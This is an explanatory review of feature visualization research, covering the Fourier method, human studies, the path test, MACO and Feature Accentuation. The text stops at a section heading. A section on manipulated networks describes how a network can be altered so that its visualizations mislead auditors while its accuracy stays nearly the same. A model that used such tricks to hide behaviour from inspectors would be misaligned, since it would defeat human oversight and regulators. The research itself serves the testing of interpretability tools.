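# Feature visualization after the reliability critiques: MACO, Feature Accentuation and VITAL

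## How feature visualization works and why its reliability was questioned

Feature visualization is a technique for studying neural networks that process images. It generates a synthetic image that strongly activates one chosen part of a network, and researchers inspect the image to work out what that part responds to. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal parts. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced it in 2009, and it became popular after Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert's *Feature Visualization* (2017) described a method that produced much clearer images.

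An image-recognition network passes a picture through a series of layers, and each layer computes a large set of numbers from the previous layer's output. A unit is the part of the network whose behaviour a researcher wants to explain. It can be a single neuron, which covers one region of the picture, or a channel, a group of neurons that apply the same filter, one at each position. It can also be an output score, which measures the evidence for one class such as "cat". A unit's activation is the number it produces for a given image. For a channel, researchers usually average over all positions.

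Much of the work on feature visualization uses Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet), a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its early layers respond to edges, and later ones to textures, patterns and finally parts of objects, according to Google Research's announcement of the article *Feature Visualization* (2017).

A simpler way to study a unit is to run a dataset through the network and keep the photographs that activate the unit most, called its natural exemplars. But photographs show many things at once. Dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces, so dog photographs may not reveal which of the two the unit responds to. Olah and colleagues argued that a synthetic image can separate what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it. That claim is the main reason to prefer synthesis to a dataset search, and researchers later tested it.

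### Activation maximization

The usual way to make a feature visualization is activation maximization. It starts from an image x of random noise and measures the unit's activation a(x). Because the network is differentiable, a computer can work out for every pixel whether a small change would raise or lower the activation, and by how much. This set of values is the gradient. The procedure then moves the image a small step in the direction of the gradient and repeats:

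x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x

Here η is the step size. Gradient ascent finds only a local maximum, as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) points out, so a different starting image may give a different result.

In this bare form, the method produces images full of noise and fine, meaningless patterns that still activate the unit very strongly. There are vastly more possible pixel arrangements than photographs, and many of them strongly activate a unit without resembling anything a camera would record. Olah and colleagues connect these patterns with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a network. They do not fully understand why the patterns form, but they suspect the operations that shrink the image between layers, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

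Researchers therefore add a second term to the objective. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, give the general form:

maximize a(x) − λ · R(x)

R(x) is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Nobody has a formula for R that captures exactly what makes an image natural, so researchers use substitutes, such as penalizing differences between neighbouring pixels or blurring the image slightly at each step. Both suppress noise, but also genuine edges.

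A much stronger option is a learned image prior, a separately trained image generator that keeps the result realistic. However, a viewer can then no longer tell which details come from the network under study and which come from the generator. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that weaker, hand-designed constraints may also introduce outside biases.

### The standard Fourier method

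The method of Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, called the standard Fourier method here, has the optimizer adjust the image's frequency components instead of its pixels.

Any image is a sum of striped wave patterns of different widths and directions. Wide stripes (low frequencies) carry the broad areas of light and dark, while narrow stripes (high frequencies) carry edges and fine texture. Each pattern has a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its peaks). An edge appears where the peaks of many patterns line up. If the patterns shift out of position, the edge dissolves, even though their magnitudes stay the same. Fel and colleagues cite psychophysical experiments in which people's recognition of objects depended on phase, not magnitude.

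The method computes the image as x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z). The list z holds one complex number for each frequency, which encodes both magnitude and phase. The fixed weights w boost the low frequencies, ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and F⁻¹ is the inverse Fourier transform, which turns frequencies back into pixels. The optimizer can change everything in z.

The method optimises frequency components instead of pixels because neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, whereas frequency components are largely uncorrelated. Gradient steps in the frequency representation therefore favour smoother, more coherent changes. The method also removes correlations between colours. Olah and colleagues were not certain whether it only speeds up optimisation or also leads to different maxima, but they saw fewer high-frequency patterns when they used it without any other constraint.

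The second technique is random transformation. Before each step, the method pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, rescales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops the padding. A noise pattern that works only at one exact pixel alignment loses its effect, while a larger shape such as an eye keeps it. Olah and colleagues ran 2,560 steps for most of their images. To show that a unit responds to several different things, they also generated several images at once and rewarded differences between them.

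Researchers still use the recipe. *Probing the Probes* (2025), for example, adopted it because plain optimization produced high-frequency artifacts. It is also the baseline for the newer methods MACO, *Feature Accentuation* (2024) and *VITAL* (2025). Those methods followed, or appeared alongside, four criticisms that bear on whether a visualization can be trusted.

### Do the images help people?

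For years the case for feature visualization rested largely on how convincing the pictures looked. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the pictures help people predict what a unit does. In the main version of the task, participants chose which of two new photographs would strongly activate a channel of Inception-V1, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. For reference, they saw nine images that strongly activated the channel and nine that activated it as little as possible. These were either visualizations from the standard Fourier method or natural exemplars. In a control condition, participants saw no reference images.

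The first experiment covered 45 channels and had ten participants, all familiar with this type of network. They answered correctly in 82% of trials with visualizations (plus or minus 4 points) and 92% with natural exemplars (plus or minus 2). Without reference images, their accuracy was close to chance. They were also more confident with natural exemplars than with visualizations, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster.

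The gap was wider in a second experiment, which had 23 participants, 10 of them experts, and covered 80 channels. Participants scored 72% with visualizations and 91% with natural exemplars. When they saw only a single strongly activating image, they scored 64% and 73%. Experts did not perform significantly better than lay people, and performance did not differ significantly between randomly picked channels and channels chosen for their reputation as easy to interpret.

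One objection is that the test images were photographs, which gives natural exemplars an unfair advantage. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly meant to show how a unit behaves on natural images, so this is the right test. This is a good reply for most uses, although they accept that their task does not test other applications, such as comparing two networks. They also found that the synthetic images activated the channels roughly ten times as strongly as the natural exemplars did. When they stopped the optimization at natural activation levels, the images showed hardly any meaningful features.

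Perhaps natural exemplars help people recognize similar photographs, while visualizations still show more precisely which detail causes a unit to activate. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this with a different task. Participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit, each with a square patch covering a different place. One patch reduced the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more strongly. Someone who knows what causes the activation should be able to tell which patch hides that cause.

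In the experiment, 323 crowdsourced participants and two experts (the paper's first two authors) completed more than 12,000 trials. The crowdsourced participants scored 67% with visualizations in the main results (the abstract gives 68%) and 60% with no reference images. They scored between 66% and 67% with natural exemplars, with a mixture of exemplars and visualizations, and with photographs blurred except for the key patch. The experts scored only 1 to 6 points higher, so careless participants do not explain the low scores.

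Very simple strategies also did nearly as well. Always choosing the copy in which the main object remained visible would have scored about 63%. Reference images of any kind therefore helped only a little, and visualizations had no special advantage in revealing causes. One limitation is that every patch had the same size and shape, so a patch could not always cover exactly the part of the picture that mattered.

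Both studies used a single network. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) extended the prediction task to nine networks and 767 units, with more than 1,900 participants. Natural exemplars helped participants more than visualizations did in every network tested with both. One of these networks had been trained to resist adversarial examples, which some researchers had expected to produce better visualizations. Its visualizations did improve on those of its ordinary counterpart, but they still helped less than natural exemplars. The study omitted visualizations for vision transformers, a newer type of network, because the researchers found no generally accepted way to make them.

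### The path test

These experiments show that visualizations are less helpful than hoped, but they don't explain why. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) suggests a possible reason, which is that a synthetic image of a cat and a photograph of one may both produce a high "cat" score while activating quite different intermediate units. If so, the synthetic image reveals little about how the network processes photographs.

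Their check, the path test, uses output scores in Inception-V1, because the class to which each of these units responds is known. For a pair of images, the authors record all the activations in a layer and calculate the Spearman rank correlation, which is high when the units that rank highly for one image also rank highly for the other. They do this for pairs of photographs from the same class, for pairs from different classes, and for visualizations paired with photographs of the same class. They then rescale the last of these:

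score = (visualization − different class) / (same class − different class)

A score of 1 means that a visualization resembles photographs of its class as closely as those photographs resemble one another, and a score of 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph of something else would. The researchers estimated that one part of the full comparison would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so they drew 10 classes at random, made 10 visualizations for each and calculated only a sample of the correlations. They also excluded photographs that the network misclassified.

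The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result. Some difference in the earliest layers would be harmless, since a visualization doesn't need the fine texture of a photograph. However, the scores stayed low in the middle layers, where units respond to parts of objects. A useful visualization of a cat should activate the same units there as a real cat does.

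A reviewer asked whether the visualizations fail because they are unlike the network's training images. Geirhos and colleagues checked this with two other sets of photographs. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, but standard networks lose roughly 10 to 15% in accuracy on it. NINCO contains no ImageNet classes. In all but the last few layers, activations were still much more similar between photographs of the same class in either set than between visualizations and ImageNet photographs. Unfamiliarity could therefore explain the failure only if the visualizations are much further from the training images than NINCO is.

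Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge the test's main limit, which is that passing is necessary for trust but not sufficient. Suppose a unit responds to grass, and every cow in the training data stands on grass. A realistic picture of a cow in a field would pass, but it could lead someone to conclude wrongly that the unit detects cows. Natural exemplars pass automatically because they are photographs, so a method could score well by producing images that look like photographs without isolating what the unit responds to. The published result also covers only output units in one network, visualized with one method.

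### Manipulated networks

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its visualizations mislead, while its behaviour on photographs barely changes. In one demonstration, they manipulated the visualizations of all the output units of Inception-V1, and the network's accuracy on ImageNet validation photographs fell from 69.1% to 68.7%.

This matters most for auditing, because some researchers have proposed using feature visualization to inspect AI systems. A company could in principle use such an alteration to hide part of a model's behaviour from a regulator. The paper presents the demonstration mainly as a proof of concept and concedes that this scenario may rarely be plausible. It also notes that once a trick is public, a way to detect it is easy to develop, although new tricks would probably follow. Even so, an auditor should not rely on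 visualizations alone when inspecting a network that someone else trained. Natural exemplars do not fully solve the problem, because other researchers have found ways to manipulate them too.

### What a peak leaves open

The last criticism is mathematical and would apply even if the optimization worked perfectly. Geirhos and colleagues treat a unit as a function f that assigns each image an activation between 0 and 1. They assume that visualization gives a researcher the images with the highest and lowest activations, and both values. They then ask how well the researcher could predict the activation for a new image.

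A researcher can always predict the midpoint between the highest and lowest values, which is never wrong by more than half the range. The theorem states that no other rule for turning the visualizations into predictions can guarantee a smaller error. For any rule, there is some unit with exactly the same visualizations for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image.

A simple case, adapted from the proof, shows why. Let the input be a single number x between 0 and 1 instead of an image, and take two functions, f and g, that run in straight lines between these values:

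| x | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(x) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| g(x) | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both functions have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1. At x = 0.5, however, f is at its minimum and g is at its maximum. A researcher who knows only the two end points cannot tell which function is in front of them. A guess of 0.5 is wrong by 0.5 in either case, and any other guess is worse for one of the two. (Each function also has a flat stretch at one extreme, but a very slight tilt would remove the ties and leave nearly the same gap.)

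The theorem holds for neural networks in general, and even for functions that only rise or only fall. A companion result shows that the researcher cannot reliably tell whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Strong additional knowledge can help, such as a known, low limit on how quickly the activation changes with the image. Making the picture more realistic does not help by itself. The argument also applies to natural exemplars, since they too show only the top of the activation range.

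Geirhos and colleagues explain that the theorem is compatible with the human studies, in which people did better than chance, because it is a worst-case result. It means that a misleading unit can always exist, not that trained networks usually contain one. A person may interpret one unit correctly, but another possible unit with the same visualizations would mislead them, and there is currently no way to know in advance which kind they are looking at. The counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but nobody yet knows how often training on real photographs produces them.

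The task in the first human study was also easier than the one in the theorem, because participants chose between two photographs from opposite extremes of a unit's range. In their nine-network study, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task for two of the networks with test photographs from slightly less extreme points in the range, keeping the reference images the same. Accuracy fell close to chance with visualizations and also dropped sharply with natural exemplars.

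## MACO: fixing an image's frequency content and optimizing the rest

Fel and colleagues developed MACO (Magnitude Constrained Optimization) because the standard Fourier method fails on newer networks. That method gives readable images for VGG, an older convolutional network, but its images for vision transformers and deeper convolutional networks such as ResNets are cluttered and hard to interpret, however many random transformations the optimizer applies.

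To find out why, the researchers generated visualizations for all 1,000 ImageNet classes on a vision transformer (ViT) and averaged the magnitudes of their frequencies, then did the same for ImageNet photographs. The visualizations had far more energy in the high frequencies than the photographs. Visualizations of VGG and the small early network LeNet did not show this excess. Fel and colleagues suspect that the standard method's boost to low frequencies stops working in very deep networks, so high frequencies eventually spoil the image.

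### The algorithm

MACO prevents the optimizer from changing the magnitudes at all. It first calculates the average magnitude of each frequency over a large set of photographs, such as ImageNet. This list of averages, r, needs to be calculated only once. The method then describes an image by r and a list of phases φ, and only the phases can change:

maximize over φ: E_τ [ a( τ( F⁻¹( r ⊙ e^(iφ) ) ) ) ]

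Here τ is a random transformation of the image and E_τ is the average over such transformations. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Draw a random phase between −π and π for every frequency.
2. Combine the phases with the fixed magnitudes and convert the result to pixels.
3. Add random noise of up to 0.1 to each pixel, in either direction. Then crop the image to a random part, on average 25% of it, and resize that part.
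4. Measure the unit's activation and move every phase a small step in the direction that raises it.
5. Go back to step 2, for 256 steps in total.

MACO has no penalty R(x), so there is no λ to tune. It also adjusts half as many values as the standard method and needs two kinds of transformation, compared with ten in the researchers' version of the standard method.

A row of four pixels shows what the constraint allows. Suppose the magnitudes are (4, 2, 0, 2). The first is the sum of the pixel values, so the average brightness is 1. The second and fourth describe the same wave, which completes one cycle across the row. (They come as a pair because pixel values are real numbers.) The third belongs to the fastest possible alternation of light and dark, which is absent here. The pixel values are then

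x_n = 1 + cos(πn/2 + φ), for n = 0, 1, 2, 3

and only φ is left to choose:

| Phase φ | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| π/2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If a unit responds to brightness in the last pixel, gradient ascent moves the phase from 0 towards π/2, and that pixel rises from 1 to 2, the highest value any phase can give. The standard Fourier method could also increase the magnitudes, making the pixel brighter still.

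### Natural magnitudes do not make a natural image

Changing the phase of a single wave only shifts it, but the phases of the many thousands of waves in a full-sized image together determine its shapes. In a classic 1981 demonstration, described in *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (Yıldırım, 2026), Oppenheim and Lim combined the magnitudes of one image with the phases of another. The result was recognizable as the image that supplied the phases.

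Because magnitudes carry so little of an image's content, fixing them at natural values does not make the image natural. MACO starts from noise that combines scrambled phases with ImageNet's average magnitudes, so its first image already satisfies the constraint. The constraint rules out one fault, excess fine detail, but any recognizable shape has to come from the network's gradients and the two augmentations. The claim in the paper's abstract that constant magnitudes "ensure that generated explanations lie in the space of natural images" is therefore too strong.

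The justification for fixing the magnitudes also comes from experiments on people, but networks may use magnitude more than people do. Yıldırım cites earlier work in which convolutional networks relied on it too heavily by human standards. When Yıldırım repeated the 1981 swap on the input images of two small classifiers, their predictions followed the image that supplied the phases only about 14% of the time. Such swaps combine photographs of two different things, so they don't test MACO directly, but they suggest that MACO could miss some of what a unit responds to. If a unit responds to an unusually large amount of fine texture, MACO can gather the available texture in one part of the image, but it can't add more.

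### The transparency map

Feature visualizations often contain repeated patterns and filler, which viewers may mistake for something meaningful. MACO therefore also produces a map of the areas that mattered most during the optimization.

The map requires almost no extra computation. To work out how to change the phases, the computer must first calculate how the activation depends on each pixel, because

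∂a/∂φ = ∂a/∂x · ∂x/∂φ

At every step, MACO adds the absolute value of the first factor on the right to a running total for each pixel. Pixels with a high total stay opaque in the final image, while those with a low total fade out. This resembles SmoothGrad, which makes an attribution map by averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image. But MACO's map covers the whole optimization, so a region can score highly because it affected the activation early on, when the image was still mostly noise.

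### The benchmark

Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the standard Fourier method on three networks: ViT, FlexiViT (a vision transformer that can divide images into patches of different sizes) and ResNetV2 (a deep convolutional network). They made 500 visualizations per network, each maximizing the output score of an ImageNet class, and calculated three metrics.

The plausibility score is the distance between a visualization and photographs of its class, measured in the network's intermediate layers. FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares the set of visualizations with a set of photographs, using the last layer of another network, Inception v3. The transferability score is the accuracy of six other classifiers at predicting each visualization's class.

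| Score | Method | FlexiViT | ViT | ResNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility (lower is better) | MACO | 1,473 | 1,097 | 1,248 |
| | Standard Fourier | 1,815 | 1,817 | 1,837 |
| FID (lower is better) | MACO | 231 | 242 | 313 |
| | Standard Fourier | 250 | 258 | 318 |
| Transferability, lowest to highest of six classifiers | MACO | 64–96% | 48–84% | 82–97% |
| | Standard Fourier | 25–61% | 25–62% | 20–64% |

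MACO did better than the standard method on every score, and each of the six classifiers recognized its images more often. Plausibility distances fell by 19 to 40%, but FID fell by only 2 to 8%. FID is 0 when two sets of images have the same statistics, so by this measure MACO's images are still far from photographs.

The plausibility score is the measure in the paper most similar to the path test, since both compare visualizations with photographs inside the network. However, it lacks the path test's reference point, the similarity between photographs of the same class. Without that, we can't tell whether a distance of 1,097 is nearly natural or far off.

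Transferability has a different weakness, which is that a faithful visualization can score lower. Suppose a network recognizes a fish partly by the hands of the person holding it, and other networks do not. A faithful visualization would include the hands, which might make the other classifiers recognize it less often. A high score shows that an image contains what classifiers in general associate with the class, which may not be what the network being visualized uses.

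Fel and colleagues describe the benchmark as a first attempt and accept that no single score is sufficient. They left out methods with a learned image prior because such methods would score well simply by producing realistic pictures. This was sensible, but it also means that a good score is evidence of realism, not of a correct explanation. Other researchers retested MACO in the 2025 paper on VITAL.

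### What each component contributes

Fel and colleagues ran an ablation study on FlexiViT, removing MACO's components one after another to see what each contributes. They also recorded the activation, here the output score for the class. The plausibility values are much lower than the benchmark's for the same network (for the complete method, 572 here against 1,473 in the benchmark), so they should be compared only with one another.

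| Version | Plausibility (lower is better) | FID (lower is better) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 571.7 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| Without transparency | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| Also without crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| Also without noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Standard Fourier | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Standard Fourier without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

Removing both augmentations from MACO raised its images' activations from about 5 to 11.7 but made the images less plausible. The images that activate a unit most strongly are therefore not the most realistic ones, and a method that aims for realism gives up some of the activation it is meant to maximize. Still, MACO's images were more plausible than the standard method's and reached a higher activation when both methods used all their transformations.

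In the last row of each group, which used no transformations, MACO had a slightly better plausibility score than the standard method (707.3 against 735.9) but a slightly worse FID (324.5 against 312.5). Natural magnitudes alone made little difference, which is consistent with the scrambled-phase argument. Most of the improvement appeared when the researchers combined them with transformations, and the crops had the largest effect on FID. The ablation does not show how much MACO's large crops would have helped the standard method, which used its own ten transformations instead.

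### The human study

The final version of the paper includes an experiment with people, which the researchers ran in September 2023. It closely followed the patch task of Zimmermann and colleagues, in which participants choose between two partly covered copies of a photograph.

The researchers recruited 191 people online and excluded 17 who scored significantly below chance. Guessing rarely produces such low scores, so some of the 17 may have misread the question. Each of the remaining 174 saw one of four things beside the photographs:

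- visualizations from the standard Fourier method
- MACO visualizations with the transparency map applied
- MACO visualizations without it
- nothing (the control condition).

Every participant completed 57 trials, which covered 19 classes in each of three networks: VGG16, ResNet50 and ViT. The classes included peacock, llama, hot dog and computer mouse.

Fel and colleagues analysed the answers with a regression that estimates differences in log-odds. The odds are the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of a wrong one, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. Both MACO conditions beat both alternatives:

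| Comparison | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|
| MACO without transparency, against control | 0.92 |
| MACO with transparency, against control | 0.69 |
| MACO without transparency, against standard Fourier | 0.66 |
| MACO with transparency, against standard Fourier | 0.43 |

To see what this means in practice, take someone who answers 60% of trials correctly. Their odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the log-odds are about 0.41. Adding 0.66 gives 1.07, which corresponds to about 74% correct. An increase of 0.43 would take the same person to about 70%. (The 60% is only an example, not a score from the study.)

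The transparency map made no significant difference, and the standard method did not differ significantly from the control condition of showing nothing. The coefficients imply that the standard method was 0.26 above the control, so it may still have a small benefit that the study could not establish.

ViT was significantly harder to interpret than the other two networks. The researchers conclude that MACO still helps people understand deeper models. However, they used a regression in which each method helps equally on all three networks, choosing it over a more complex one that let the benefit vary and fitted about equally well. The reported coefficients therefore do not show how much MACO helps on ViT, the kind of network it was meant for.

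### How much the study proves

The result is meaningful evidence in MACO's favour, because earlier human studies had found little or no advantage for synthetic images. Three features of the study's design limit what we can conclude from it.

All the units were output scores for objects with familiar names, so a participant who recognized a peacock in the visualization could choose the copy in which the peacock was less covered. Being told the class name might have helped just as much. The experiment shows that MACO's images convey the class better than the standard method's, but most uses of feature visualization concern units inside the network, where nobody knows in advance what a unit responds to.

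The study also had no condition with natural exemplars, which had done about as well as visualizations or better in the earlier studies. Because it compared MACO only with the standard method, it cannot show whether MACO works as well as a few well-chosen photographs.

Finally, the researchers changed the placement of the patches. In a pilot with 42 people, the patch meant to lower the activation as little as possible often landed on the background, which made the answer so obvious that participants in the control condition scored 83% without any visualizations. The researchers therefore put that patch on another object or on a different part of the same object. This was reasonable, since a task that people can solve without visualizations cannot show whether visualizations help, but it means the results are not directly comparable with those of Zimmermann and colleagues.

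### Path test, manipulation and the authors' own caveats

Fel and colleagues posted MACO in June 2023, the same month Geirhos and colleagues posted the first version of their paper, so it is mainly a response to the earlier human studies. Fel and colleagues did not run the path test or try MACO on a manipulated network. *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues, 2024) later found that MACO's images of a manipulated vision transformer were misleading too.

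Fel and colleagues also acknowledge that realistic images do not necessarily explain a network well, and that their three scores do not measure whether the images help people. They add that an informative visualization may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images, for example to reveal a spurious feature that the network relies on, but MACO's constraint does not allow this. They recommend using feature visualization alongside other methods.

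### From single neurons to concept directions

The paper itself includes one such combination. A network may represent something like "dog's head" as a pattern across many neurons, known as a direction or concept, while a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Fel and colleagues extracted concepts from a ResNet50 with CRAFT, a method that breaks activations down into a smaller set of recurring patterns, and used MACO to make an image for each. Their website, Lens, presents the results for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and pairs each MACO image with crops from photographs that activate the same concept, so viewers can check one against the other.

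Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), repeats the MACO results but cautions that the human study's neuron-by-neuron testing may be a poor way to judge a visualization method, because single neurons can be ambiguous. Fel suggests a parallel study that uses concept directions instead.

Later researchers have mostly applied MACO to directions of this kind. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) looked for concepts shared by three vision models, DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any one input. The researchers trained one sparse autoencoder for all three models, then used MACO's procedure to make an image of the same feature for each model.

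Simple shapes and textures appeared at a larger scale in the images for DINOv2 than in those for the other two models. One feature responded to brown grass in photographs, but some of its visualizations also contained birds, which Thasarathan and colleagues take as a sign that animals influence the feature too. Visualizations can add clues like this to natural exemplars, but the influence of animals remains a hypothesis because the evidence comes only from looking at the images. A direct test would be to remove the birds and measure whether the activation falls.

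Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, provide numbers on how much the choice of unit matters. Their system explains a classifier's prediction in words. It finds the six neurons that contributed most to the prediction, uses MACO to make an image that activates them together, and matches that image to short descriptions. As a check, they gave the MACO images back to the classifier and counted how often it predicted the same class as for the original photograph, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs:

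| Network | Ordinary neurons | Sparse autoencoder features |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92% | 83% |
| ViT | 11% | 99% |
| DINO ViT-S/8 | 8% | 89% |

Passing this check is weak evidence that an image is a good explanation, since an adversarial pattern could also pass. Failing it is more informative. The two transformers rarely assigned MACO's images of their most important neurons to the right class, even though the images had natural magnitudes. Yamauchi and colleagues attribute this to transformers mixing several features within each neuron. The problem largely disappeared when the same visualization method was applied to a different choice of units.

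## Feature Accentuation: exaggerating what a unit sees in a real photograph

MACO and the standard Fourier method both start from noise and show what a unit responds to in general. Researchers often need to know what it responds to in a particular image. For example, if a network labels a photograph of a barber shop as a truck, they want to know what in the photograph raised the truck score, which a picture of a typical truck does not explain.

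Attribution maps answer part of that question by showing which regions of the photograph influenced the score, but they don't show what the network detected there. Chris Hamblin and colleagues, who first posted *Feature Accentuation* in February 2024, wanted to show both. Their method starts from the photograph, called the seed image, and changes it to raise the unit's activation. A viewer can then compare the two versions to see where the image changed and what appeared there.

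Earlier attempts to start from a photograph tended to fail on ordinary networks in one of two ways. Without constraints, strange shapes spread across the picture, as in Google's DeepDream images. If the optimizer had to stay close to the original, it made changes too faint to see, as in an adversarial example. Researchers had obtained clear results only by using networks trained to resist adversarial examples or by adding a learned image prior. Hamblin and colleagues use neither, so anything new in the image comes from the network under study.

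### The loss

The method maximizes the unit's activation minus a penalty for moving away from the seed image:

maximize over z: E_τ [ a(τ(x)) − λ · ‖h(τ(x)) − h(τ(x₀))‖ ], with x = F⁻¹(w ⊙ z)

Here x₀ is the seed image and x is the current image, built from frequency components as in the standard Fourier method. The function h gives the activations of an early hidden layer, and the double bars denote straight-line (Euclidean) distance. With λ = 0, this is ordinary feature visualization starting from a photograph.

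The procedure works as follows:

1. Convert the seed image into frequency components.
2. Draw 16 random crops, from very small to almost the full image, and apply each one to both the current image and the seed image.
3. For each crop, measure the unit's activation and the distance between the two images in the hidden layer. Average the results.
4. Move the frequency components a small step in the direction that raises the average.
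5. Go back to step 2, for 100 steps in the paper's main experiments.

Both images need the same crop because the penalty would otherwise compare, say, an animal's head with its tail. Much of the distance would then come from the cropping rather than from any change to the image.

Small crops sharpen the result because the optimizer in effect zooms in and edits details. If all the crops are small, tiny unwanted objects appear throughout the picture, so Hamblin and colleagues use a mixture of sizes. They also warn that a step size suited to random noise may be too large when starting from a photograph. The image can move far from the photograph in the first few steps and never return to it.

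### Why the penalty does not use pixels

Penalizing pixel differences, the obvious way to keep an image close to a photograph, is flawed because pixel distance may not match how similar the images look to a person. Hamblin and colleagues illustrate this with three grey images: one uniformly dark, one uniformly light, and one with stripes of both shades. To a person, the striped image is clearly the odd one out, especially if the shades are so similar that the two uniform images look the same. Measured in pixels, though, the striped image lies between the other two.

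A row of four pixels is enough to check this. Let the dark row be (0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4), the light row (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and the striped row (0.4, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5). As a crude stand-in for the edge detectors in a network's early layers, take the differences between neighbouring pixels:

| Pair | Distance in pixels | Distance in neighbour differences |
|---|---|---|
| Dark and light | 0.20 | 0 |
| Dark and striped | 0.14 | 0.17 |
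| Light and striped | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A pixel penalty is therefore smaller for faint stripes than for a uniform change in brightness, although the stripes are more visible and affect the network more. When Hamblin and colleagues used such a penalty, faint patterns appeared across the whole image, particularly in the background. When they applied the penalty in an early hidden layer instead, the changes were concentrated on the relevant objects and the background stayed smooth.

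The layer should not be too late either. Late layers discard much of an image's detail, so two images that look very different can produce similar activations there. Penalties in late layers led to visible distortions. Several early layers gave similar, good results.

### Choosing λ and the image representation

If λ is too small, the penalty has little effect and the whole picture changes. If it is too large, the result looks the same as the seed image. Hamblin and colleagues checked whether a user has to search for the useful range between these extremes every time. They pushed 50 random photographs, each towards the class with its second-highest score, using values of λ from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁶. The useful range differed considerably between Inception-V1 and VGG11 but not much between photographs, so a user can usually set λ once for a given layer of a network.

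Hamblin and colleagues also tried MACO's representation, with the magnitudes fixed at those of the seed image instead of the ImageNet average. The results were slightly noisier and had less contrast than with the standard Fourier representation, and they concluded that MACO was too restrictive for this purpose. One likely reason is that MACO cannot increase an image's total contrast. The hidden-layer penalty also already limits unnatural changes, so MACO's constraint is less necessary.

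This judgement was based on example images for one network, Inception-V1, and the paper suggests that MACO may suit deeper networks better. Its other examples come from AlexNet, VGG11, SqueezeNet and ResNet18. None of these is a vision transformer, the type of network on which the standard Fourier method had struggled.

### The iguana and the school bus

Hamblin and colleagues show that an accentuation does not always exaggerate something already present in the photograph, although viewers will naturally assume that it does. They pushed a photograph of an iguana towards the classes whose scores it lowered most, including "school bus", and the image changed substantially. Someone who saw only the result might wrongly conclude that the network had found something bus-like in the iguana.

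The amount a photograph changes does not indicate how strongly the original showed the feature. A photograph that already shows the feature perfectly is at a local maximum, so the optimizer leaves it almost unchanged, while an unrelated photograph may change a great deal.

The remedy is to hide the parts of the accentuation where the original photograph did not contain the feature. This requires an attribution map of the original, but software normally scales each map to its own highest and lowest values. The region of the iguana with the highest value therefore appears bright even if no region supports "school bus".

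Hamblin and colleagues therefore scale the map against values from many photographs. The user picks two percentiles of those values, which give a lower limit L and an upper limit H. The visibility of a region with attribution u is then:

- 0 if u ≤ L
- (u − L) / (H − L) if u lies between L and H
- 1 if u ≥ H.

Suppose L is 2 and H is 10. A region with a value of 6 is half visible. If the iguana's values for "school bus" are all below 1, the whole accentuation is hidden. If a photograph full of bananas has values for "banana" above 10 everywhere, all of it remains visible.

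The mask is necessary, but it brings back some of the problems of attribution maps, which the paper criticizes. It can work with any attribution method, so it can only be as accurate as the one the user chooses. It also shows which regions contributed to the unit's activation, but not whether the shape drawn there resembles what the unit originally responded to. Hamblin and colleagues did not measure how often the mask hides an invented feature or leaves one visible.

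The paper uses feature accentuation to explain several misclassifications. In a photograph of a barber shop that the network labelled as a truck, accentuation turned a wrinkled curtain into the side of a truck. In a photograph of archery labelled as a chainsaw, it turned orange-tipped arrows into the handle and their grey shafts into the blade. These explanations are plausible, but the paper does not report testing them, for example by covering the curtain or the arrows and measuring whether the score for the wrong label falls.

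### The path test

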